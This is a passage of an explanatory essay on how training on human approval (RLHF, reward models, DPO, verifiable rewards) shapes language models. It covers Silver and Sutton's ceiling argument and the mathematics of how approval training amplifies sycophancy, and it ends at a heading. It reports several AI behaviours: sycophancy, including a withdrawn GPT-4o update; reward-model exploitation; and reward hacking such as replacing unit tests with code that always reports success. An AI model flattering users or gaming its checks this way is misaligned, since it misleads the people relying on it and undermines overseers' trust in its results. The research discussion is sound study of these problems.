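# Does training on human approval limit what language models can contribute?

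## How human approval becomes a training signal

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text before it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as networks like this. Their developers then train them further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests, and part of that training uses human approval. People compare the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred answers more probable. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used in 2022 to build InstructGPT and then the first ChatGPT.

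Critics argue that training on human approval limits a model to what people already accept. They say a correct answer gets no reward if no rater recognises it as correct, while a flattering answer may get a high one. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, concluded in 2025 that rewards based on human judgement limit what a model can discover. Whether the critics are right depends partly on what a rater's choice contributes to training and how much else contributes to it. Here, *approval reward* means any training signal that scores an output by whether people, or a model imitating them, judge it good.

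### One prompt, stage by stage

Developers first train a network to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of writing, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer the user. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms in two sentences, and stopped. The base model already contained the fact, and the later training changed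 what the model did with it.

The first stage after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers, token by token. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but the data are different. InstructGPT needed about 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, in 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other language models. Human approval affects SFT only when someone decides which examples to include.

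Suppose the fine-tuned model now produces two answers to the question about 2006. Answer A gives Bush's name and the dates of both terms, and answer B gives only the name. A rater reads both and picks one. Since both are correct, the choice reflects some other preference, such as one for completeness or brevity. In the simplest version of the task, the rater doesn't give a reason or say how much better the chosen answer is. Lambert reports that OpenAI gathered comparisons on 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT.

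Reinforcement learning produces far more answers than people could read, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small added layer, which returns a single number for a prompt and an answer together. The standard way to connect those numbers to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical formula for paired comparisons:

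P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If 60% of raters choose the fuller answer about 2006, the score gap that reproduces that split is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A 90% majority corresponds to a gap of about 2.2. Developers fit the reward model by minimising the loss, −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over all recorded pairs. In the 60% example, a gap of about 0.41 gives a loss of 0.51 for each vote for A and 0.92 for each vote for B, and no other gap gives a lower average.

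This formula's predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them. No score therefore means "correct" or "useful", and the better of two wrong answers still gets the higher score. The formula also puts all raters on one scale. If 60% of people always prefer the answer with dates and 40% never do, the fitted gap is 0.41, the same as if every rater preferred it 60% of the time. Lambert similarly objects that a reward model at best reduces preferences with many dimensions to one number, and that low agreement among raters may hide real differences in what they needed.

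### The objective, and what holds it back

With a reward model in hand, developers run the reinforcement learning itself. The model receives a prompt and generates answers, the reward model scores each one as a whole, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π_ref the model at the start of this stage. In words: make the average reward as high as possible, minus a charge for moving away from the starting model. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has departed from another, and β sets the price. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it began.

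If the starting model gives each of the two answers about 2006 half the time, moving to 90% for A and 10% for B raises the average reward by 0.4 × 0.41, or about 0.16. The KL divergence from the starting model is then about 0.37. The resulting penalty is about 0.04 when β is 0.1, which is less than the gain in reward, but 0.37 when β is 1, which outweighs the gain from a move this large.

Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments from a limited set of comparisons. It can give a high score that no person would have given to text unlike anything in those comparisons, and an optimiser with enough freedom will find such text. Lambert treats this over-optimisation as unavoidable when the target is a learned approximation of preference. The penalty protects the quality of the answers, but it also keeps the trained model's output close to the starting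 model's, and some of the evidence on lost variety depends on which of these effects is stronger.

### Signals that replace the rater

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the recorded pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with each measured against its probability under the starting model. Lambert describes it as solving the same optimisation problem as RLHF with fewer components. The training signal still comes from the raters' choices, so DPO also misses whatever those choices fail to capture.

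With AI feedback, a language model chooses between answers instead of a person. Developers write down principles, and the model compares two answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. Its picks then serve as training data, just as a person's would. This is still an approval reward, though an indirect one, because people write the standard and a model applies it. A more recent form breaks the standard into a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a language model judges an answer against explicit criteria, one at a time, and a formula combines the marks into a single reward. This reward depends heavily on the quality of the judge. Rubrics can involve both approval and checking, because a criterion such as "names George W. Bush" has a right answer, while "reads warmly" is a matter of taste.

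A checkable reward comes from a test of the output, such as a proof checker, a software unit test or a comparison with a known answer. For the question about 2006, a short program could look for the right name. Answers A and B would both score 1, and an answer naming Al Gore would score 0 however well it was written. Researchers call training on such tests reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and most of it concerns mathematics and code. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes preference-based reward models as opaque but applicable almost anywhere, and checkable rewards as reliable but limited to outcomes that a program can check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* points out that even with a check for correctness, developers may also want to reward style, consistency or length, and must decide by how much.

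Another kind of signal, the grounded reward, measures what happens after someone uses an output, such as whether a proposed compound works in the laboratory. Raters give approval before the proposal is tested, whereas a grounded reward can be assigned only once the result is known.

### The mixture in current models

RLHF was central to InstructGPT's recipe, but later recipes gave it a smaller role. Tülu 3 followed its million SFT examples with about a million preference pairs and then a small run of checkable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, moved further from RLHF. According to Lambert's summary, DeepSeek began with more than 100,000 worked examples of reasoning, used checkable rewards on reasoning problems until the gains levelled off, fine-tuned on about 800,000 selected samples, and added reward models of general preference only in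 a last round, alongside more reasoning problems. In 2026, several developers train a specialist model for each domain with extensive reinforcement learning, then train one final model to reproduce all the specialists' skills. Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew on nine specialists. An assistant trained this way may have learned its mathematics mainly from one kind of reward and its manner from another.

The companies with the most capable models confirm that they combine several training signals. The most direct statement is in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update for being too eager to please. OpenAI described fine-tuning on ideal answers "written by humans or existing models", followed by reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. These rewards reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line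 with the company's written specification of model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI said that the relative weights of the rewards shape the model's final behaviour, but it did not publish the weights. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's earlier notice about the same update, names thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users as one of the signals.

Documents from 2026 disclose less. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety and capability report that accompanies a release) describes training on a "proprietary mix" of data, followed by post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution. It also mentions paid workers who help through "preference selection" and reviews problems in the environments where the models underwent reinforcement learning. Anthropic therefore used both human preference and task-based training,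 but the card's account of the training process gives no quantities for either. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the model's reasoning to reinforcement learning without naming the source of the rewards. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form completed for the European Union, gives more detail about the data, which included interactions from ChatGPT and Codex users, synthetic text from GPT-5.4 and later models, and examples of office work by experienced professionals. The form covers training content, and OpenAI's answers don't mention reward.

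Open models fill only part of the gap. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and finds no open model, as of 2026, whose makers released both their complete human preference data and the method of collecting it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* cites recent technical reports as a sign that large developers now use rubrics, model-written judgements and programmed checks, but how much they rely on each is unknown.

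This secrecy limits what anyone can infer from a finished product. A commercial model that proves a theorem may have learned to do so entirely from checkable rewards, so its success does not show that approval training is harmless. If the same model flatters its users, the cause may be one badly weighted signal. Evidence about the effects of approval training has to come mainly from experiments that vary only that training, and from models whose makers released a copy after each stage.

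### Three ways in which approval could limit a model

Testing the critics' claim requires a measure of success other than approval. Here, a *useful contribution* means an output that is correct or valuable by a standard other than whether a rater immediately likes it, such as a proof checker, a laboratory result, or the judgment of specialists who had time to work through the output. It need not be novel, and people may also like it. This definition is harder to apply to art. When Lambert asked two assistants for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, no fact could settle which poem was better. A poem can still qualify if readers return to it or critics come to value it, but a rater's immediate approval is not enough.

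The claim that approval limits useful contributions combines three possibilities, which could hold or fail separately.

One possible limit is recognition, meaning that raters cannot reward what they fail to recognise. If a rater compares a correct proof with a subtly flawed one and can follow neither, the choice is close to a coin toss. The fitted gap between the two proofs is then close to zero, so training does little to favour the correct one. This limit would be supported if outputs that pass an independent check regularly tied or lost in raters' comparisons, and if models trained on those comparisons failed to improve on the same kind of task. Evidence against it would be a model trained on approval alone that passed checks its raters could not have carried out, and passed them more often than its own starting model did. The comparison with the starting model is needed because the ability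 might otherwise have come from text prediction.

Narrowing is a reduction in the range of answers a model gives. A base model sampled a hundred times on one prompt may give dozens of different replies, and the trained model only a few. Researchers call a large reduction diversity collapse. The reduction alone proves little, because some of what disappears is useless, such as the plant breeders' rights in the answer about 2006. Stronger evidence of a limit would be useful solutions that appear among the base model's samples but never among the trained model's. If the missing answers were worthless, or if a differently worded prompt brings them back, the limit is weak or absent. Researchers also need to measure the effect of each training stage separately, because SFT and checkable rewards can reduce variety too.

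Displacement occurs when pleasing answers push out correct ones that the model could have given. Its most familiar form is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The sign of displacement is that approval rises during training while the accuracy of the same answers stalls or falls. Displacement is not the explanation if both rise together, or if accuracy falls by as much in a model trained the same way without an approval reward. A rater who picks a wrong answer may have believed it was correct or simply found it more pleasing, and the record of choices looks the same in both cases. Showing the rater the correct answer helps to tell them apart. If the rater then switches, the problem was failure to recognize the correct answer, whereas continuing to prefer the pleasing answer is evidence of displacement.

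## The argument for a ceiling, and the reply that judging is easier than producing

Of the three possible limits, critics of approval training have argued most directly for recognition. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) contend that an agent rewarded by human judgement cannot discover strategies that its judges undervalue. They use "agent" for any system that acts and learns from reward, which includes a language model writing an answer. Sutton received the Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning, and Silver led Google DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, a game-playing program they present as a contrast. Most of their essay forecasts agents that will learn from long experience in the world. Their argument against approval takes up one paragraph and has three premises.

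### From prejudgement to a ceiling

The first premise is that, in current practice, an expert judges whether an agent's proposal is good or picks the best of several. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement" because the expert decides before anyone has acted on the proposal. Their examples include a health assistant's advice and a scientific agent's suggested experiment.

The argument's second premise is that a reward based on an expert's approval reflects what the expert expects to happen, and the expert may be wrong. Suppose an agent proposes two ways to strengthen an alloy: a standard heat treatment that will do little, and an odd one that will work. The expert has seen many odd ideas fail and prefers the standard treatment. Nobody tests either treatment during training, so no result corrects the expert's choice.

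Finally, reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring proposals more likely, so the trained agent suggests the unusual treatment less often, even though it was the better idea. Silver and Sutton conclude that relying on prejudgement usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on what the agent can achieve.

They add that an agent that learned from the thoughts and expert answers of 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one that learned from those of 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. People got beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments. They say an agent that never does this would become an echo chamber of existing human knowledge.

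The premises imply that approval training cannot favour a strategy while raters keep marking it down. The "usually" in the conclusion depends on how often raters mark down the better strategy. That is an empirical question, and the answer surely differs between alloys and birthday speeches. Silver and Sutton give no measurement of it. They also don't say how high the ceiling is. Their premises place it at the best work raters can recognise, which may be far better than anything the raters could produce.

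### Why AlphaZero had no such ceiling

AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It started with the rules but no human games, and no person rated its moves. The rules determined the winner of each game, and the program's neural network learned from these results which positions tend to lead to a win. The program then used its improved estimates to choose moves in later games. In the talk abstract *The Era of Experience*, Silver (2025) credits this learning from experience with AlphaZero's victories over Go, chess and shogi champions. According to Silver and Sutton, the program also found fundamentally new strategies in chess and Go, which changed how people play.

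If grandmasters had instead scored each of its chess moves on sight, a sacrifice that paid off forty moves later would have received the same low score as an unsound one, and training would have made both rarer. Training on the results of games corrected any such bias. It used a vast number of games, and determining each result took almost no effort.

Few tasks outside games can be scored so exactly. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier systems of this kind never moved from closed problems, with one exact reward, to open-ended ones. Their comparison therefore changes both who supplies the reward and whether the task has an exact score. AlphaZero is good evidence that a program can surpass human understanding when the score is exact, but much weaker evidence about legal memos, which have no such score.

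The researcher Andrej Karpathy drew a similar contrast in *RLHF is just barely RL*, but for a different reason. Karpathy wrote that developers can run RLHF for only a few hundred or a few thousand steps before the language model starts to exploit errors in the reward model. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, did not have this problem. The KL penalty restrains this over-optimisation, and the raters themselves might still see that the resulting answers are bad.

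### Grounded rewards have blind spots too

Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards, and they count human feedback as grounded when it reports consequences, such as whether a cake tasted good, how tired someone felt after exercise, or how much a headache hurts. By contrast, an expert who calls a recipe good after only reading it is prejudging the cake.

This qualification covers more of language-model training than one might expect. A joke is meant to amuse its reader, so a reader who laughs has shown that it worked. The same is largely true of a poem. But a patient who likes a piece of medical advice, or a programmer who approves code without running it, has reported only a first impression. The argument for a ceiling is therefore strongest where an answer's value depends on what happens later rather than on the reader's reaction.

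Grounding doesn't prevent flattery either. Silver and Sutton's list of signals from the world includes exam results, energy consumption and "likes". A thumbs-up in ChatGPT is a like, and OpenAI used such clicks to help train the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew for flattering users.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, makes a broader version of this objection in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. If an agent is rewarded for improving someone's fitness, as measured by steps on a wearable tracker, it can raise its reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on passing unit tests, the agent can replace the tests with code that always reports success. These examples show that a measured consequence can be as poor a stand-in for the goal as an expert's opinion. Byrnes is not defending approval, since he agrees with Silver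 and Sutton that learning from experience will produce superhuman abilities. He is mainly worried that powerful agents trained this way would be indifferent to human welfare.

On the question of useful contributions, shyamal (2026) gave a better answer in a short post on X, objecting that Silver's framing assumes the reward fully specifies the task, which is untrue in most of the economy. For example, METR, which evaluates AI systems, gave early-2025 coding agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agents often wrote working code that the projects could not easily use as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general code quality. Human reviewers caught these faults, which the automatic tests had missed. An agent rewarded only for passing the tests would have gained nothing by fixing them.

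Silver and Sutton partly anticipate this. They suggest that users' feedback could adjust how a reward function selects and combines measured signals, so that a little human data guides a great deal of learning from experience. Human judgement would then keep a lasting role wherever nobody can write down in advance everything that matters. Byrnes and shyamal don't answer Silver and Sutton's point about undervalued strategies, since neither argues that raters recognise good work when they see it.

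### Judging what one could not produce

In the same post that disparages RLHF as a form of reinforcement learning, Karpathy argues that for many kinds of problem, a person can pick the best of a few candidate answers much more easily than write the ideal one. His example was a poem about paperclips. If raters wrote the poems and the model imitated them, the raters' skill as poets would limit the training data. If they only choose between poems, their taste matters instead, and most people are better at judging poems than writing them.

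The gain can accumulate. The model writes several poems, the rater picks one, and training makes poems like it more common. The next batch is better on average, and the rater chooses again without needing to write any poems. This works as long as the model sometimes produces something better than its usual output and the rater notices it.

Sutton accepts the core of this reasoning. In a talk covered by The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as a process of variation, evaluation and selective retention. Evaluation can come from a checkmate or a valid proof, but he allowed that it can also come from people, such as users choosing the best of several generated images. Human choice can therefore contribute to discovery, but only to discoveries that the people choosing can appreciate.

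On some tasks, judging work can be almost as hard as producing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a model that writes an entire code base. The code may contain many subtle bugs, and people are bad at finding bugs, as the state of existing software shows. A reviewer might need almost as much skill and time as the original programmer. Leike proposes using a second model to point out suspected bugs, because confirming a reported bug is easier than finding it.

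### The backflip, the summaries and InstructGPT

Leike also co-wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), the best-known demonstration that people can train a system to do what they cannot do themselves. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips. One of them watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned from these choices while the robot trained to score well on it, and clips of the robot's latest attempts were used for the next comparisons. The researchers wrote no formula for a good backflip and gave the robot no demonstration to copy. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat in less than an hour, from 900 comparisons.

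The group also ran the method on tasks with a numerical score, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons gave results close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than running the standard algorithm on the true score. An agent acting at random rarely passes another car, so it could learn little from the score, but raters could recognise and reward any progress towards passing before the agent managed it.

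These results rule out a ceiling set by the rater's own ability to perform or specify a task. They provide little evidence about strategies that raters misjudge, since anyone can recognise a backflip. They also depended on fresh comparisons throughout training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

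Sometimes the obstacle is the reward model. *Preference Transformer* (2023) used 300 human comparisons to train Hopper, a simulated robot, to do a double backflip. Training failed with a reward model that scored each moment separately, because it could not track the number of rotations. It succeeded with one that took the preceding sequence into account.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) brought approval training to language in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained some models only to imitate short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They trained others further, against a reward model built from about 65,000 human comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-only model ten times larger. They preferred those of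 a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for length.

The larger model, trained to imitate human-written summaries, did slightly worse than those summaries, while a much smaller model trained on human approval did better. The human summaries were easy to beat, however, because each was only a line or two that a Reddit user had typed under a post. Raters could also check a summary by reading a short text, so good summaries were easy to recognize.

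Stiennon and colleagues took unusual care to make raters' preferences reflect the quality of the summaries. In an earlier OpenAI project, raters had approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. This time the researchers trained the raters, answered their questions and monitored how often the raters' judgments matched their own. Raters also wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post. That step recorded the summary's actual effect on a reader, so it comes close to a grounded reward.

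Some of the gap between preference and merit remained. Length accounted for about a third of the larger feedback-trained model's advantage over its imitation-only counterpart. The reward model was also more biased towards length than people were. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the new version 76% of the time and the reward model only 63%. As the researchers trained models further against an early reward model, human ratings first rose and then fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The raters could still see the decline, so in this case the limit was in the reward model, as Karpathy describes.

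OpenAI then applied the method to general requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter base model, GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. Much of this preference was for answers that addressed the request at all, since GPT-3 often failed to do what the user asked. Supervised fine-tuning also contributed to the preference, along with RLHF.

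Merit also improved on at least one measure. On tasks meant to be answered only from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information about 21% of the time, compared with about 41% for GPT-3's. Truthfulness was harder to measure. The researchers thank two colleagues in their acknowledgements for pointing out that automatic scoring on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, had overstated the gains of the models trained with reinforcement learning.

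### Blind raters and noisy raters

Whether human error creates a ceiling depends on the kind of error, and two small calculations show why.

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 10 and raters cannot tell apart answers that score 7 or higher. Before training, half of a model's answers are 5s, 40% are 7s and 10% are 9s. Raters prefer a 7 or a 9 to a 5 but split evenly between a 7 and a 9, so 7s and 9s earn the same reward. Strong training on this reward can eliminate the 5s, which leaves 80% of answers at 7 and 20% at 9. The ratio of 7s to 9s is still four to one, because changing it would increase the KL penalty without raising the reward.

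Average quality has risen from 6.2 to 7.4, which is above the level where the raters can no longer tell better answers from worse ones. The model could already write 9s, and they became more common because training removed some of the weaker answers. But this reward can't raise quality any further. The 9s stay at one in five, and if the model happens to write a 10, the reward doesn't make another one more likely. A million more comparisons by the same raters would still produce a gap of zero.

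It is worse if raters undervalue the better answers. If they choose the 9 over the 7 only 40% of the time, the fitted gap is about −0.41 and training makes the 9s rarer. Silver and Sutton describe this situation. A flat reward may also be uncommon, because raters who can't see a difference in quality may decide by length or a confident tone, and training then pushes the model towards those features.

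Now suppose raters can see the difference but are careless. Each picks the better answer 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows how often a majority vote picks the better answer.

| Votes on the pair | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

With enough votes, the correct order emerges almost every time, and the fitted reward gap settles near +0.41. More reliable raters would produce a larger gap, and so a stronger push toward the better answer for the same β, but the direction would be the same. Developers rarely collect 101 votes on one pair. Instead, they rely on the reward model to pool votes from many similar pairs, which has the same averaging effect if it can detect what the better answers have in common.

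Raters' systematic blind spots therefore cap what approval can teach, but random errors don't necessarily. The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues illustrate both. They compared human raters with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score. On the robotics tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, so extra comparisons could make up for the raters' mistakes. In the arcade game Qbert, an agent trained on the program's choices eventually played almost as well as one trained on the score itself. But an agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of Qbert were too confusing to judge.

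Real panels make both kinds of error. In the summarisation project, a single rater agreed with the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters agreed 77% of the time. If all pairs had been equally hard and all mistakes independent, the majority should have agreed about 81% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from mistakes that the raters shared, which more votes would not remove. Some may instead come from certain pairs being harder than others, and Stiennon and colleagues report that the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

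## What the mathematics says approval training amplifies

Raters' blind spots and biases determine which answers training favours. How strongly training favours them depends on the KL penalty. An exact formula gives the result for an idealised version of RLHF, and researchers have used the formula to study how training affects flattery, familiar wording and minority tastes.

### The optimum

Take one prompt, and suppose that training could set the probability of each possible answer freely, as long as the probabilities added up to one. The quantity to maximise is still the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model:

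Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximising something under a constraint. The constraint adds a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1). Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β · (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

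Since β and λ are the same for every answer, the logarithm of the new probability is the logarithm of the old one, plus r(y)/β, plus a constant. Taking exponentials:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence from π to π*. Any departure from π* therefore lowers the objective, so π* is the only optimum.

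Training to this optimum therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. An answer that had zero probability before training still has zero probability afterward. But language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so whether a model could already give an answer is a matter of degree.

Repeated approval training can make a rare answer the usual one, even if raters prefer it only modestly. Suppose a model produces an unusually good answer once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model scores it 4β above everything else. Training multiplies the odds of that answer by e⁴, or about 55, which raises its probability from 0.1% to about 5%. If β is 0.1, raters need to prefer the answer only 60% of the time to give it an advantage of 4β. If developers then train the model again from this new starting point, and raters still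 prefer the answer as strongly, its probability rises to about 75%.

If raters miss the answer's merit, its advantage is zero and its probability stays at one in a thousand. Its probability can also fall without anyone marking it down. If raters give an extra 4β to half of the other answers for better formatting, Z rises to about 28, and the good answer's probability falls to about one in 28,000.

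### When agreement earns a reward

The formula applies equally to features of an answer that nobody intended to reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used it to study agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Their first theorem gives the exact change in the rate of agreement. They write β for the inverse of the usual penalty, and in the usual notation the theorem is

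new rate − old rate = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is calculated over the starting model's own answers. If answers that agree with the user tend to have larger weights exp(r/β), the covariance is positive and training makes the model more sycophantic. If corrections tend to have larger weights, the covariance is negative and training makes the model less sycophantic.

For example, suppose the starting model endorses a false belief 30% of the time, and every endorsement scores 2β more than every correction. The odds of endorsement are 3 to 7 before training. Training multiplies these odds by e², about 7.4, raising them to about 3.2 to 1, so the model endorses the belief 76% of the time. If corrections instead score 2β more than endorsements, endorsement falls from 30% to about 5%.

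A slight bias among raters can produce a gap of 2β. If β is 0.1, the gap is 0.2, which under the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer 55% of the time. But the starting model must already be somewhat uncertain for training to have much effect. If it endorses the belief only 1% of the time, the same gap raises that to only about 7%.

When training is weak (a large β), the direction of change depends only on which group has the higher average reward. With stronger training, a few very high scores can matter more than the average, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction reverses. Suppose that endorsements always score 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually tactful, scores 3. The average correction then scores 0.3. With β at 2, endorsement rises from 30% to 34%. With β at 0.5, the tactful corrections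 outweigh the endorsements, and endorsement falls from 30% to 7%.

#### The condition on raters

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap back to the raters. For every possible pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they take the log-odds that a rater picks the agreeing one, then average over the pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, this average equals the gap in mean reward, so weak training increases sycophancy when the average is above zero and reduces it when below. If the choices fit only roughly, the result is guaranteed only when the raters' bias is large enough to outweigh the error.

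The reward can favour correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other one in ten is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds of agreement winning is about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters would prefer agreement to truth. A rater may like the more supportive answer without sharing the user's belief, which would be displacement. Or the rater may share the misconception and think the agreeing answer is correct, which would be a failure of recognition. They conjecture, but did not test, that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button works this way, whereas a hired rater usually judges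 answers to somebody else's question.

They also derive a correction, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

penalty = β · log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average among its correcting ones. In the example above, the penalty is exactly 2β, and endorsement returns to 30%. Among models no more sycophantic than the starting model, the corrected model is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result, so it keeps as much as possible of what else the raters taught. The correction does not reduce the original 30%. It also depends on a detector that can tell endorsement from neutrality, and a model in training may learn to exploit that detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues proved that the correction is optimal but did not train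 a model with it.

#### What real reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues measured how often the reward favours agreement in practice, which the mathematics alone does not establish. They took questions from factual benchmarks and added pressure from a user, such as a mistaken guess ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to an answer the model had already given. For each prompt, they collected 64 answers from a model instructed to support the user and 64 from the same model instructed to correct errors. They scored all 128 with public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, which other groups had trained on human comparisons.

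Corrective answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of them. That share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The figure is rough. An answer written to be supportive also differs in tone, and a reward model may score it higher for its tone rather than its agreement. The experiment did not control for length either. Some prompts hardly involve a false belief, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models are also much smaller than those commercial developers often use.

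The second experiment tested whether these gaps predict behaviour, using best-of-N selection. A model writes N answers and the reward model keeps the highest-scoring one, so a larger N selects more strongly for high reward without any training. If a model endorses a false belief 30% of the time and every endorsement outscores every correction, the highest-scoring of four answers is an endorsement 76% of the time, because only 24% of batches contain four corrections. If every correction outscores every endorsement, the figure is under 1%.

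Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by whether the measured reward gap favoured agreement or correction, then applied best-of-N to answers from a different model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Sycophancy rose with N in the first group and fell with N in the second. The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winners, so the agreement between theory and result is partly built in. Still, the gaps measured on staged answers persisted when another model answered without the staging instructions, which was not guaranteed. A version of that second model trained further with RLHF was also more sycophantic, although this is a single pair of models.

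### When familiar wording earns a reward

Raters may also prefer text that resembles what they have read before. Psychologists have found that people like familiar things more and judge easily processed statements to be truer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the corresponding tendency in preference data typicality bias, and they treat it as a cause of diversity collapse. Their model splits the reward into two main parts:

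r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

The first part is the answer's real merit. The second uses the starting model's own probability as a measure of how conventional the answer is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r_true(y)/β) · π_ref(y)^(α/β) = π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is zero, γ is 1 and nothing changes. If α is positive, training raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than one, which makes likely answers even more likely. Suppose the starting model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time. If α equals β, γ is 2, and the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 becomes 0.36 to 0.16, so the trained model gives them about 69% and 31% of the time.

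Rare answers lose much more. A conventional answer that appears 10% of the time starts with a lead of 100 to 1 over the one-in-a-thousand answer from the earlier example. When γ is 2, that lead grows to 10,000 to 1. If raters also recognise that the rare answer is better and give it an advantage of 4β, the lead shrinks by a factor of 55, to about 180 to 1, which still leaves the rare answer further behind than it began.

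#### Evidence from HelpSteer

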